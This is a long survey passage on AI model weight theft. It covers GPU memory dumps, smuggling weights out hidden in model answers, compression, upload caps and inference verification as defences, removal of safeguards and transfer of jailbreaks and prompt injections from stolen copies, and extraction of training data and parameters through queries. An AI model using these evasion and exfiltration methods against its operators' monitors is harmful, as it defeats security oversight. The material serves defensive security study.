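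PyTorch models took between one and 11 minutes to recover, while TensorFlow models took between 17 minutes and almost six hours. TensorFlow links its records more loosely and leaves old ones in memory. In one case AiP had to discard 849 tensors that had plausible shapes but were broken or no longer in use.

The time depended much more on these records than on the number of weights. In one version of TensorFlow, a model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than one with 94.6 million. This would help a thief targeting a large language model, which has far more weights but not proportionally more records. AiP also worked on two models that were still training, in ten snapshots taken five minutes apart. The capture method paused the program while copying GPU memory, so the weights could not change during the copy.

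However, the largest model tested had 94.6 million weights, and a model with 70 billion has 740 times as many. All the tests used a single GPU, and none used a large language model or a dedicated serving program like vLLM. AiP also relies on nobody having disguised the framework's records. Each new framework version needed three to five extra definitions, so extending the tool to vLLM looks like ordinary engineering work, but nobody has reported doing it.

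The bigger restriction is that capturing all of a machine's host memory normally takes root control. AiP therefore matters most in the cases described earlier where an intruder has root control but can't copy the weight file directly. Going by these results, that intruder would probably end up with an exact copy.

### Rebuilding a model from GPU memory alone

A co-tenant who has taken over the GPU's page tables, or a specialist with a probe, may have no host records. Jain and colleagues tested what such an attacker could do with a language model. They dumped GPU memory with a modified driver, as in the laboratory tool described earlier, and grouped adjacent pages into segments. They then tried the segments in different orders until the rebuilt model gave the known correct output for a test input.

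With vLLM's normal layout, the researchers could rebuild up to 11 GB, or 16 layers of a Llama model, in about eight hours. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in their paper, has 32 layers, so even without any defence the test apparently stopped short of a complete language model. It is still the closest anyone has publicly come to rebuilding one.

Their defence, CloakLM, undermines the assumptions this method relies on. It loads the layers in random order, scatters each tensor's pages around GPU memory, and fills the PCIe bus with harmless traffic to slow anyone copying data over it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges that sat on adjoining physical pages fell from 91.41% to 2.38%. With CloakLM in place, the researchers could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same eight hours.

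A count of the possible orders explains why. The pages are 2 MB each, so 64 MB is 32 pages, and the number of ways to arrange them is

$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

No computer could try every possible arrangement. With the normal layout, most pages are already next to the ones they belong beside, so the attacker has far fewer pieces to arrange.

But if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, most of its pages will closely resemble the public model's pages, so a thief could match them one at a time instead of trying every order. The ArrowMatch attack on phone models, mentioned earlier, relied on this kind of comparison. A full dump may also contain the GPU's page tables, which the thief could use to undo the scattering. Jain and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who had adapted to it, though they acknowledge that determined attackers may eventually get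 around it.

They also set a demanding target, that rebuilding the model should cost more than training an equivalent one from scratch. An eight-hour test can't show that they met it, because training a large model takes months and a thief with a stolen dump could keep working for as long.

The evidence on PCIe listening is weaker still. The researchers had no bus analyser, so they recorded the transfers in software and simulated the packets a listener would have seen. The model was a small two-class image classifier. Shuffling the layers cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

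A real listener might do better than the simulated one. In the Hermes attack, researchers read the GPU's commands to learn which data belonged to which layer, and shuffling the layers does not remove that link. Jain and colleagues reply that modern serving software records the sequence of commands once and then replays it, so the bus carries little evidence of the order while the model runs. But the software makes that recording at start-up, when a listener trying to capture the weights would probably be present.

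The paper mistakenly describes the 46 GB of memory on its L40S cards as HBM, but Nvidia sells the L40S with GDDR6. The result probably carries over to HBM, because the software arranges pages in much the same way whichever type of memory the card uses. However, the paper's "HBM dumps" are not evidence that anyone can read HBM.

CloakLM adds little overhead. Scattering the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra bus traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. Repeating the shuffle once every thousand passes through the model caused no noticeable slowdown. That overhead seems reasonable for an owner who can't use confidential computing and wants to make theft harder, as long as the owner doesn't rely on CloakLM to prevent it.

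### Getting the copy out

Copying the memory is fast, at roughly 1 GB per second over PCIe according to Jain and colleagues' figures. CloakLM's extra traffic increases the time for a 48 GB copy from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes, which only inconveniences the thief.

After that, the data may have got no further than the host's own memory or disk. The time needed to send a 140 GB model over a network depends on how conspicuous the thief is willing to be. At 1 gigabit per second:

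$$\frac{140 \times 10^{9} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 1{,}120\ \text{seconds} \approx 19\ \text{minutes}$$

At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes a thousand times as long, or about 13 days.

The higher rate is ordinary for a server's network connection but large for a service that sends people text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. By that estimate, even the slower transfer would equal the text sent to 360,000 users. A small provider should notice that much traffic, though a large one might not.

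### Making the model smaller first

The same paper examines how much compressing the weights would speed up the theft. It assumes the attacker can already read the weights but can only send them out over the network. The operator inspects all outgoing data, so the attacker must hide the weights in the model's normal answers to accounts the attacker controls. Each day there is a fixed chance that the operator discovers the theft, and an incomplete model is worth little.

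The main result is that an attacker could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days. Operators also compress models, but they need the compressed models to run quickly. A thief can accept a slow and expensive restoration, including further training, as long as it costs much less than training a new model.

The table applies the paper's assumptions to a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 2 bytes each. It uses the highest values the paper considers for the attacker's accounts and for the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

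| What the service sends its users | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

"Months to days" thus roughly describes a service that sends text and images. What the service sends matters even more than the compression. One defence the paper suggests is to keep the language model on machines that send out only text, and have other machines turn the text into speech or pictures.

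How much compression improves the attacker's chance of success depends on how likely the operator is to detect the theft. If the chance of discovery is $p$ per day and the theft takes $T$ days, the attacker succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$. The paper sets $p$ at 0.1%. At that rate, even the uncompressed 118-day theft succeeds 89% of the time, so compression adds little. If $p$ were 5%, the 118-day theft would almost always fail, while the compressed 3.7-day theft would succeed about 83% of the time.

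The evidence for the compression is mixed. The researchers ran full tests on only two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25%, the smaller model scored 56.5% before compression and 54.9% after compression to about a fourteenth of its size, which supports the lower end of the headline claim. It scored 48.4% at close to the compression assumed in the table. The larger model fell from 70.5% to 61.2% when compressed to only a seventh of its size, although it received much less training afterwards.

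The 100-fold compression at the upper end of the headline range comes from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The researchers measured how close its compressed weights stayed to the originals but did not run the full tests on it. Larger models seemed to compress better, which would be bad news for the owners of the most valuable ones. A thief who compresses this hard no longer has the exact weights, which are the main attraction of reading memory.

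### Limiting outgoing data

Because the weights are so large, limiting uploads could also protect them. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total data that inference servers can send out, at a level low enough to make stealing the weights impractical but high enough to deliver customers' answers. This would not work for emails or source code, which are small enough to fit under almost any limit.

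A cap on outgoing data is appealing because it limits theft however the attacker got in. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, observe that if only 10 GB leaves a datacentre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The device that enforces the cap has to count the traffic but doesn't need to interpret its contents. It must sit outside the machines that the attacker might control and cover the whole site, or the attacker could take a small piece from each of thousands of servers.

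A cap that is too tight hurts users, so Rinberg and colleagues looked for ways to send the same answers in fewer bits. A language model can compress text well because it predicts which word is likely to come next. With a model adapted to the subject of the conversation, they reduced chat text to about 9% of its size, compared with 18% for the same model without the adaptation. An operator who did this could set a cap about ten times lower, which would roughly cancel the thief's gain from 16-fold compression of the weights.

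They also tried a more drastic method, in which a strong model sends only yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the reply. Ten such answers let the weaker model solve between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, depending on the test. Much of that improvement came from the questioning itself. On school mathematics problems, the weaker model fixed 23% of these mistakes with the strong model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. Serving a frontier model this way would give up most of what customers are paying for.

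A cap alone may not delay an attacker much. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a 1 TB model whose service sends out about 1 TB of data a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would have the model in a day. But customers would complain long before then if their answers stopped arriving, so the attacker would have to hide the weights in answers that still looked normal.

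The paper proposes checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model picks its words partly at random, but the operator can record the starting point of the random numbers. A separate, isolated server can then repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have chosen the same words. An attacker who hides data in an answer has to replace some of those words with others. The check isn't perfect, because identical runs on real hardware can differ slightly, and an attacker can hide a little data within those differences.

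In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic to work with. A theft that would otherwise take a day would then take more than 200 days, by which time the operator might have replaced the model. If the thief could also shrink the weights 16-fold, the theft would take 90 minutes without the check and less than two weeks with it, which is still long enough for a security team to react.

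*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes limits on outgoing data as a way to give defenders time to detect and respond to a theft. These limits help little if nobody is monitoring, or if an attacker can send out the whole model before anyone reacts.

At least one developer has begun to limit how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold the company's model weights, and calls them more experimental than its other new measures. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become tight enough that even someone who had already compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. A more immediate benefit was that the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

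*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for developers who expect attacks from the most capable states, proposes a stricter version. It would keep the weights in enclosures with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, intended to hold even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. According to the draft, this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft covers a network with no outside connections, meant for development and internal use, so it does not solve the problem for a public service that has to answer millions of people.

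All of these limits apply only to data leaving through the model owner's own network, and not every thief has to use it. A co-tenant who has read the weights through a shared GPU can send them out through their own rented connection, where a large upload looks like ordinary customer traffic. The cloud provider's staff may also have other routes. A technician can copy 140 GB onto a pocket-sized drive, and the owner needs guards and a second person watching to protect against that.

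## What the weights give a thief, and what they do not

A paying customer can already put questions to the model, so a working copy is worth stealing only for what a customer cannot do. The holder of the weights can:

1. run the model without paying for it or being watched
2. train it further, on any data and for any purpose
3. remove its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests
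4. use the copy to compute attacks that also work on the live service
5. recover private data on which the developer trained it

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Downloading a model gives a person the same thing as stealing one, so experiments on these models are a reasonable guide to what a thief could do.

### Running the model unobserved

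A provider can log requests, filter answers and close accounts only on its own service. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can enforce an output filter on a copy that runs elsewhere.

In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for sums of around $1,000. Someone who tried this with their own copy would avoid the record of every request that they would leave on a provider's service. The test did not include a monitored service, so it doesn't show how often a provider would have noticed and stepped in.

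### Training it further and removing its safeguards

Anyone with the weights can continue training the model from where the developer stopped. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (*Extracting alignment data in open models*, 2025) used about 930,000 examples to train a raw language model with 7 billion weights into an assistant. The assistant matched or came close to the developer's version on six of eight tests, but was clearly worse at competition mathematics and at following instructions. Someone who had only the original model's answers would have needed another model to start from.

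Customers can buy part of this gain, because many providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers undid a model's safety training through OpenAI's paid service for less than a dollar. A provider can at least inspect the training data and refuse the job.

Safeguards are much easier to remove from a model whose weights are available, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two of these methods on several model families. Simple attacks that required no further training still got harmful answers in 16% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test.

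Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model may work better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes filtering the data for the first stage of training, since a little further training can revive an ability the developer has only hidden. The developer's own customers would then be unable to get that knowledge from the model too.

### Practising on the copy

People also get round the safeguards of live services with prompts known as jailbreaks. A customer has to find these by trial and error while the provider watches, but someone with the weights can privately calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer.

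Jailbreaks transfer best between closely related models. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) computed jailbreaks on several open models and tried them on versions of those models that had been trained further. Each version was most vulnerable to jailbreaks computed on the model it came from.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) measures this for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The target was a version of Llama trained to resist such attacks. An attack computed on a closely related model succeeded 63.9% of the time, while attacks computed on models from two unrelated families never succeeded. A little more computation using the target's own weights raised the success rate to 78.3%, though on a slightly different set of tests.

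By these figures, stealing the weights adds only about 14 percentage points if a close relative of the model is already public. Most leading closed models have no such relative, so an attacker would start nearer to zero and gain much more from the theft.

The provider can respond by changing the live model. In *Snare* (2026), attacks computed on a base model stopped working after light retraining with LoRA, a method that changes only a small set of weights. Tan and colleagues, however, found that weaknesses survive further training. The results may differ because of the particular models and attacks used. A provider that discovered a theft would be wise to retrain the model, but it should not assume that this had solved the problem.

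In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks that altered a model's internal values rather than its input worked only on the exact model for which the researchers had computed them. A thief has that exact model, but these attacks would still be useless against the live service, because its customers can send only ordinary inputs.

### Recovering training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, which customers can sometimes extract. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked four commercial models to continue the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They recovered 95.8% of the book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than a tenth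 of the text.

With the weights, researchers can measure memorisation directly. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability that it will reproduce a passage of $n$ tokens exactly is the product

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the first token, $p_2$ that of the second given the first, and so on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated this for passages of 50 tokens and counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%. The calculation takes one pass through the model. A customer who saw only answers would need about a thousand attempts, on average, to see such a passage once.

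The researchers tested 200 books on 14 models. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, and the first few words of *Harry Potter* were enough to regenerate nearly the whole book. The two studies used different models, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference in results comes from having the weights. The calculation also requires the passage in advance, so a thief can use it more easily to confirm a guess about private data than to find data nobody has seen.

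Barbero and colleagues recovered training data without such a guess. Chat services wrap each message in hidden markers that identify the speaker. The service controls these markers, but anyone running their own copy of the model can set them. By doing so, the researchers got open models to produce questions and answers like those from the last stages of their training, some nearly identical to the originals. The 930,000 examples used to train the assistant described above came from a model this way. Developers put a lot of work into collecting such data and usually keep it secret, so it is probably the most valuable training data a rival could recover. The method does not work directly on closed services.

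A thief who has both the original and the fine-tuned version of a model can also compare them to find public substitutes for the private training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public text for examples that would push the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones. A small model (355 million weights) trained on these examples sorted news articles into four subjects with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen text and 88% for the real training data. Such substitutes might help a competitor but would not expose anybody's records.

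For image models, the advantage of having the weights is less clear. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that some methods that use only a model's answers have reconstructed low-resolution training images better than older methods that use its weights. The weights probably help more at high resolution, according to the paper, but few researchers have tested answer-only methods there.

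Developers may also be able to protect particular facts. A defence called Whiteout trains a language model on camouflage data that conceal private information. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), two well-known kinds of attack that use the weights recovered none of the protected information, though a thief could try others.

### What the copy costs to run

Suppose the stolen model has a trillion weights at one byte each, and the thief has GPUs with 80 GB of memory:

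$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{80\ \text{GB per GPU}} = 12.5$$

The thief needs thirteen GPUs just to hold the weights. Those GPUs would have 40 GB left in total for the working data of users' conversations. In practice, the thief would probably use two servers with eight GPUs each.

The table shows how many 80 GB GPUs it takes to hold the weights at different levels of rounding. For comparison, it includes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights.

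| Model | 2 bytes per weight | 1 byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 70 | 35 | 18 |

Newer GPUs hold more. Each GPU in the loading test described at the start held 217 GB of weights, so five could hold a trillion weights at one byte each.

Whether the thief saves any money depends on how much they use the model. If a GPU cost $2 an hour to rent, sixteen would cost $768 a day. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price for that model as $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At $20 per million, $768 would buy about 38 million output tokens from Opus 5.5, ignoring the charge for input. A thief who needed fewer than that each day would do better to pay for the service, unless they wanted to avoid being watched. A thief who wanted only a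 few answers could also keep most of the weights in ordinary host memory, though the model would run very slowly.

A thief who wanted to offer the model to the public would need far more hardware. Moonshot had the weights of its own model, Kimi K3, but stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling it because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

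### What the weights leave out

The thief gets one version of the model, while the developer keeps improving it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the best public models in early September 2026, but Fable 5.2 had overtaken it by early December. Someone who had stolen Fable 5.1 would have had to steal again to keep up.

A commercial service also includes many parts besides the model, such as standing instructions, search, and programs that let the model carry out long tasks. An attacker with root control of the serving machine might find some of the instructions in its memory, but much of the rest runs elsewhere. Without these parts, the stolen model may perform noticeably worse than the service.

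Above all, the thief does not get the methods for building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes weights from "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A thief can use stolen weights at once without doing any research, whereas a stolen technique produces nothing until the thief applies it, but can then improve every model they build.

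Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Someone who stole the idea before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have made each of their own models more useful. The value of such an idea depends on the thief's computing power, data and engineers, so a large rival laboratory could do a lot with it and a criminal gang could do little.

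Techniques also matter because a stolen model stays as it is while everyone else's methods improve quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

A thief who steals the weights can also gain some of the know-how behind the model. The RAND report notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations used to produce them. Barbero and colleagues' results suggest that weights can also reveal some of the training data, and choosing those data well is a large part of the know-how. A skilled rival would therefore learn more from a stolen model than someone who only wanted to run it.

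### Compared with a model anyone can download

A thief would gain very little by stealing a model if an equally good one were free. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a public closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on a combined capability index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

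The lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. It also varies by test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can't tune their models to secret questions, so the longer figure may be closer to the difference a user would notice.

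Even so, a stolen model's lead lasts only months, and a slow theft could use up most of it. If free models lag by 93 days, the 118-day theft described earlier, hidden in a service's answers, would end after a free model had caught up.

For a rival company, a free open-weight model is often good enough. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer as saying that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks at up to a fiftieth of the cost. A company that openly sold a stolen model would also risk exposure and a lawsuit. It would gain more by studying the model privately, recovering training data from it, or using it without limits for distillation. These uses mainly benefit a company that already builds its own models and is close enough to the frontier to learn something new.

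Most criminals have even less reason to steal a leading model. They can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, which gives them the first three gains. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that such models are already useful to them. A stolen model would have to be enough better to justify the theft and the cost of a rack of GPUs. A criminal might still steal a model to sell it or to blackmail its owner, in which case its quality would matter only to the buyer or the victim.

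A state could make better use of a few months' lead, especially in hacking, where a slightly stronger model might find flaws that others miss. Axios reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, though Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 about ten weeks later. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the estimate is consistent with the gap being larger in some specialised skills than in general ability. A state also has more reason than most to keep its questions from a foreign company, and it might want a private copy to prepare attacks on a service that another government uses.

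These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company kept a model private for three months before release, someone who stole it on the first day of that period would be about six months ahead of the best free model. Even being able to query the model would be a gain for the thief, because no customer could buy access to it yet.

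A bank or drug company may fine-tune a small public model on its own records. No free model has learned from the same data, so general progress in AI erodes the specialised model's advantage more slowly than it erodes a general-purpose model's. The specialised model may also fit on part of a single GPU, which makes it more exposed to other customers sharing that GPU and makes a stolen copy cheap to run.

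## Extraction by queries compared with reading memory

A customer who never gets near the machine can still learn about a model from its answers. For very simple models, a customer can learn everything. How this compares with a memory read depends on what the attacker wants, and researchers distinguish three goals:

1. Exact parameters: the copy has the original's weights, or weights that are interchangeable with them.
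2. Agreement with the original: the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. This is what fidelity measures.
3. Equal skill at a task: the copy gets as many answers right as the original, but not necessarily the same ones.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, put a number on agreement. An original $f$ and a copy $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

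$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far apart two outputs may be, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which they may be further apart. Equal skill is much easier to reach than this level of agreement. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they never made a mistake on the same one.

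A complete and accurate memory read achieves all three goals at once. Queries can also achieve them for some small models, but they cannot show exactly which weights the owner uses, because different sets of weights can produce identical answers. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to change the weights in a common type of network without changing its answers. The owner could renumber the units in a layer, or double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out of it. This hardly matters to a thief, since every version computes the same thing.

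### Solving for a simple model

Logistic regression is a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

If the service returns the probability $p$, a customer can undo the squeezing:

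$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The customer chose $x$ and can compute the left-hand side, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant. With $d + 1$ linearly independent equations, the customer can solve for the weights and the constant.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested extraction by queries on models they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices at the time, each theft would have cost less than $0.10. They also copied two logistic regressions that they had set up as targets in their own accounts on Amazon's service. One took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the other took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds.

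The equations for a neural network can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the model's answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The search took a minute and a half on a laptop.

The obvious defence is to return only the predicted class, without the probability. Against this defence, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but they could still make copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

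### Finding where a unit switches on

For larger networks, searching for weights that fit becomes unreliable. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found a more exact method for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. A network with one layer of these units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; a_j \cdot x + b_j) + c$$

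where $a_j$ holds the weights going into unit $j$, $b_j$ is the unit's bias, $v_j$ is the weight coming out of it and $c$ is a constant.

If the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output also follows a straight line until some unit switches on or off, which makes a kink. The attacker can find the kink by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. On one side of it, unit $j$ contributes nothing. On the other, it adds $v_j a_{ji}$ to the slope in the direction of input $i$. The other units behave the same on both sides, so their contributions cancel when the attacker subtracts one slope from the other. Doing this for two inputs, $i$ and $k$, gives

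$$\frac{\text{change in slope for } k}{\text{change in slope for } i} = \frac{v_j a_{jk}}{v_j a_{ji}} = \frac{a_{jk}}{a_{ji}}$$

The unknown $v_j$ drops out, and repeating the measurement for every input gives all of the unit's incoming weights up to a common factor. The bias then follows from $a_j \cdot x + b_j = 0$ at the kink. The next layer can absorb the size of the common factor, but the attacker needs further queries to find its sign, which determines on which side of the kink the unit is active.

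In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its output for any input, and then treats the remaining layers as a shorter network. Errors grow with each layer. In the basic version of the attack, an error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, enough to ruin the recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues had to add a step that makes each recovered layer more precise before recovering the next.

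The largest model copied in "Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" was a digit recogniser with about 100,000 weights. Copying it took about 3 million queries, or 30 for each weight, and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003, so for any practical purpose it was as good as a copy read from memory.

However, the conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and saw the raw output at 64-bit precision. The time needed to work out the signs could also grow exponentially with the number of units.

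Later researchers have removed some of these obstacles. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported recovering a network with 1.2 million weights, using a much faster way to find the signs. But *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that their experiment started with the sizes of the weights already known. In practice, nobody could efficiently recover layers beyond the third.

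Liu and colleagues extracted eight layers using only queries, in a time that does not grow exponentially with the size of the network. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. These networks were deep but tiny, with eight units in each layer. The one trained on CIFAR-10 images has only about 25,000 weights, and 98% of them are in the first layer, which is easier to extract than the deeper ones.

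The newest work addresses limited precision and unknown architectures. Abad and colleagues use all of a network's outputs instead of one. Each output gives a separate estimate of the same ratios, so combining them averages out some of the rounding error without extra queries. The improvement was clearest at 32-bit precision. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image-recognition networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

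None of these attacks is close to extracting a large language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list the reasons in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Customers send words, so they cannot change an input by a millionth. Language models contain attention layers and other parts that these attacks cannot handle, and they often replace ReLU with smoother units that have no kinks. Services also round their outputs. At 30 queries per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need about two trillion queries even if the method worked.

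### One layer of a language model

The 2024 paper therefore starts at the other end, with the last layer. Just before choosing a word, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token:

$$z = W g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the hidden vector and $z$ is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension $h$. In a 2,048-dimensional model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each answer contains 50,000 scores, all computed from a hidden vector of only 2,048 numbers.

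An attacker who collects the scores for many prompts can see this. Written side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$, they satisfy

$$Q = W H$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors. The rank of $Q$, meaning the number of columns that are not combinations of the others, cannot exceed $h$. So the attacker keeps sending prompts until new answers stop adding anything new, and the count at that point is the hidden size. Rounding blurs the boundary, but there is a sharp drop in the size of the remaining contributions after the true number. On five of six open models, the result was correct to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which came out at 757 instead of 768 because it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

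The same data give away the layer itself. The columns of $Q$ span the same space as the columns of $W$, which lets the attacker calculate

$$\tilde{W} = W G$$

for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. The scores alone cannot reveal $G$, because a model with the matrix $WG$ and the hidden vector $G^{-1}g(p)$ would give exactly the same ones.

No commercial service returned all of the scores, but OpenAI and Google let customers see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising the scores of a few tokens at a time, an attacker could see a probability for every token. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

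| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. According to one sentence in the paper, the attack on the whole layer also worked on all five, but the results list it as not carried out on three of them, to protect the weights. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer matched the real one almost perfectly after the researchers allowed for $G$. They then deleted the data.

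Both companies changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Refusing to combine the two features in one request makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Hiding the probabilities does not stop it, because an attacker who can still raise scores can find out how large an increase each token needs to become the model's first choice. Removing the ability to raise scores would stop this, but some customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping the output to a fixed format.

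How much of a model does this recover? For one with 70 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192:

$$\frac{128{,}256 \times 8{,}192}{70 \times 10^{9}} \approx \frac{1.05 \times 10^{9}}{70 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.5\%$$

$G$ leaves about 67 million of those billion numbers undetermined. At 2 bytes per weight, the layer takes up 2.1 GB, and a co-tenant would copy it in about 12 seconds at the speed reported in *GPUBreach*. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the other 98.5% of the model, and say that learning this one layer has no immediate practical consequences. The hidden size is somewhat useful to a competitor because it roughly indicates the size of the whole model.

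### Copying the behaviour instead

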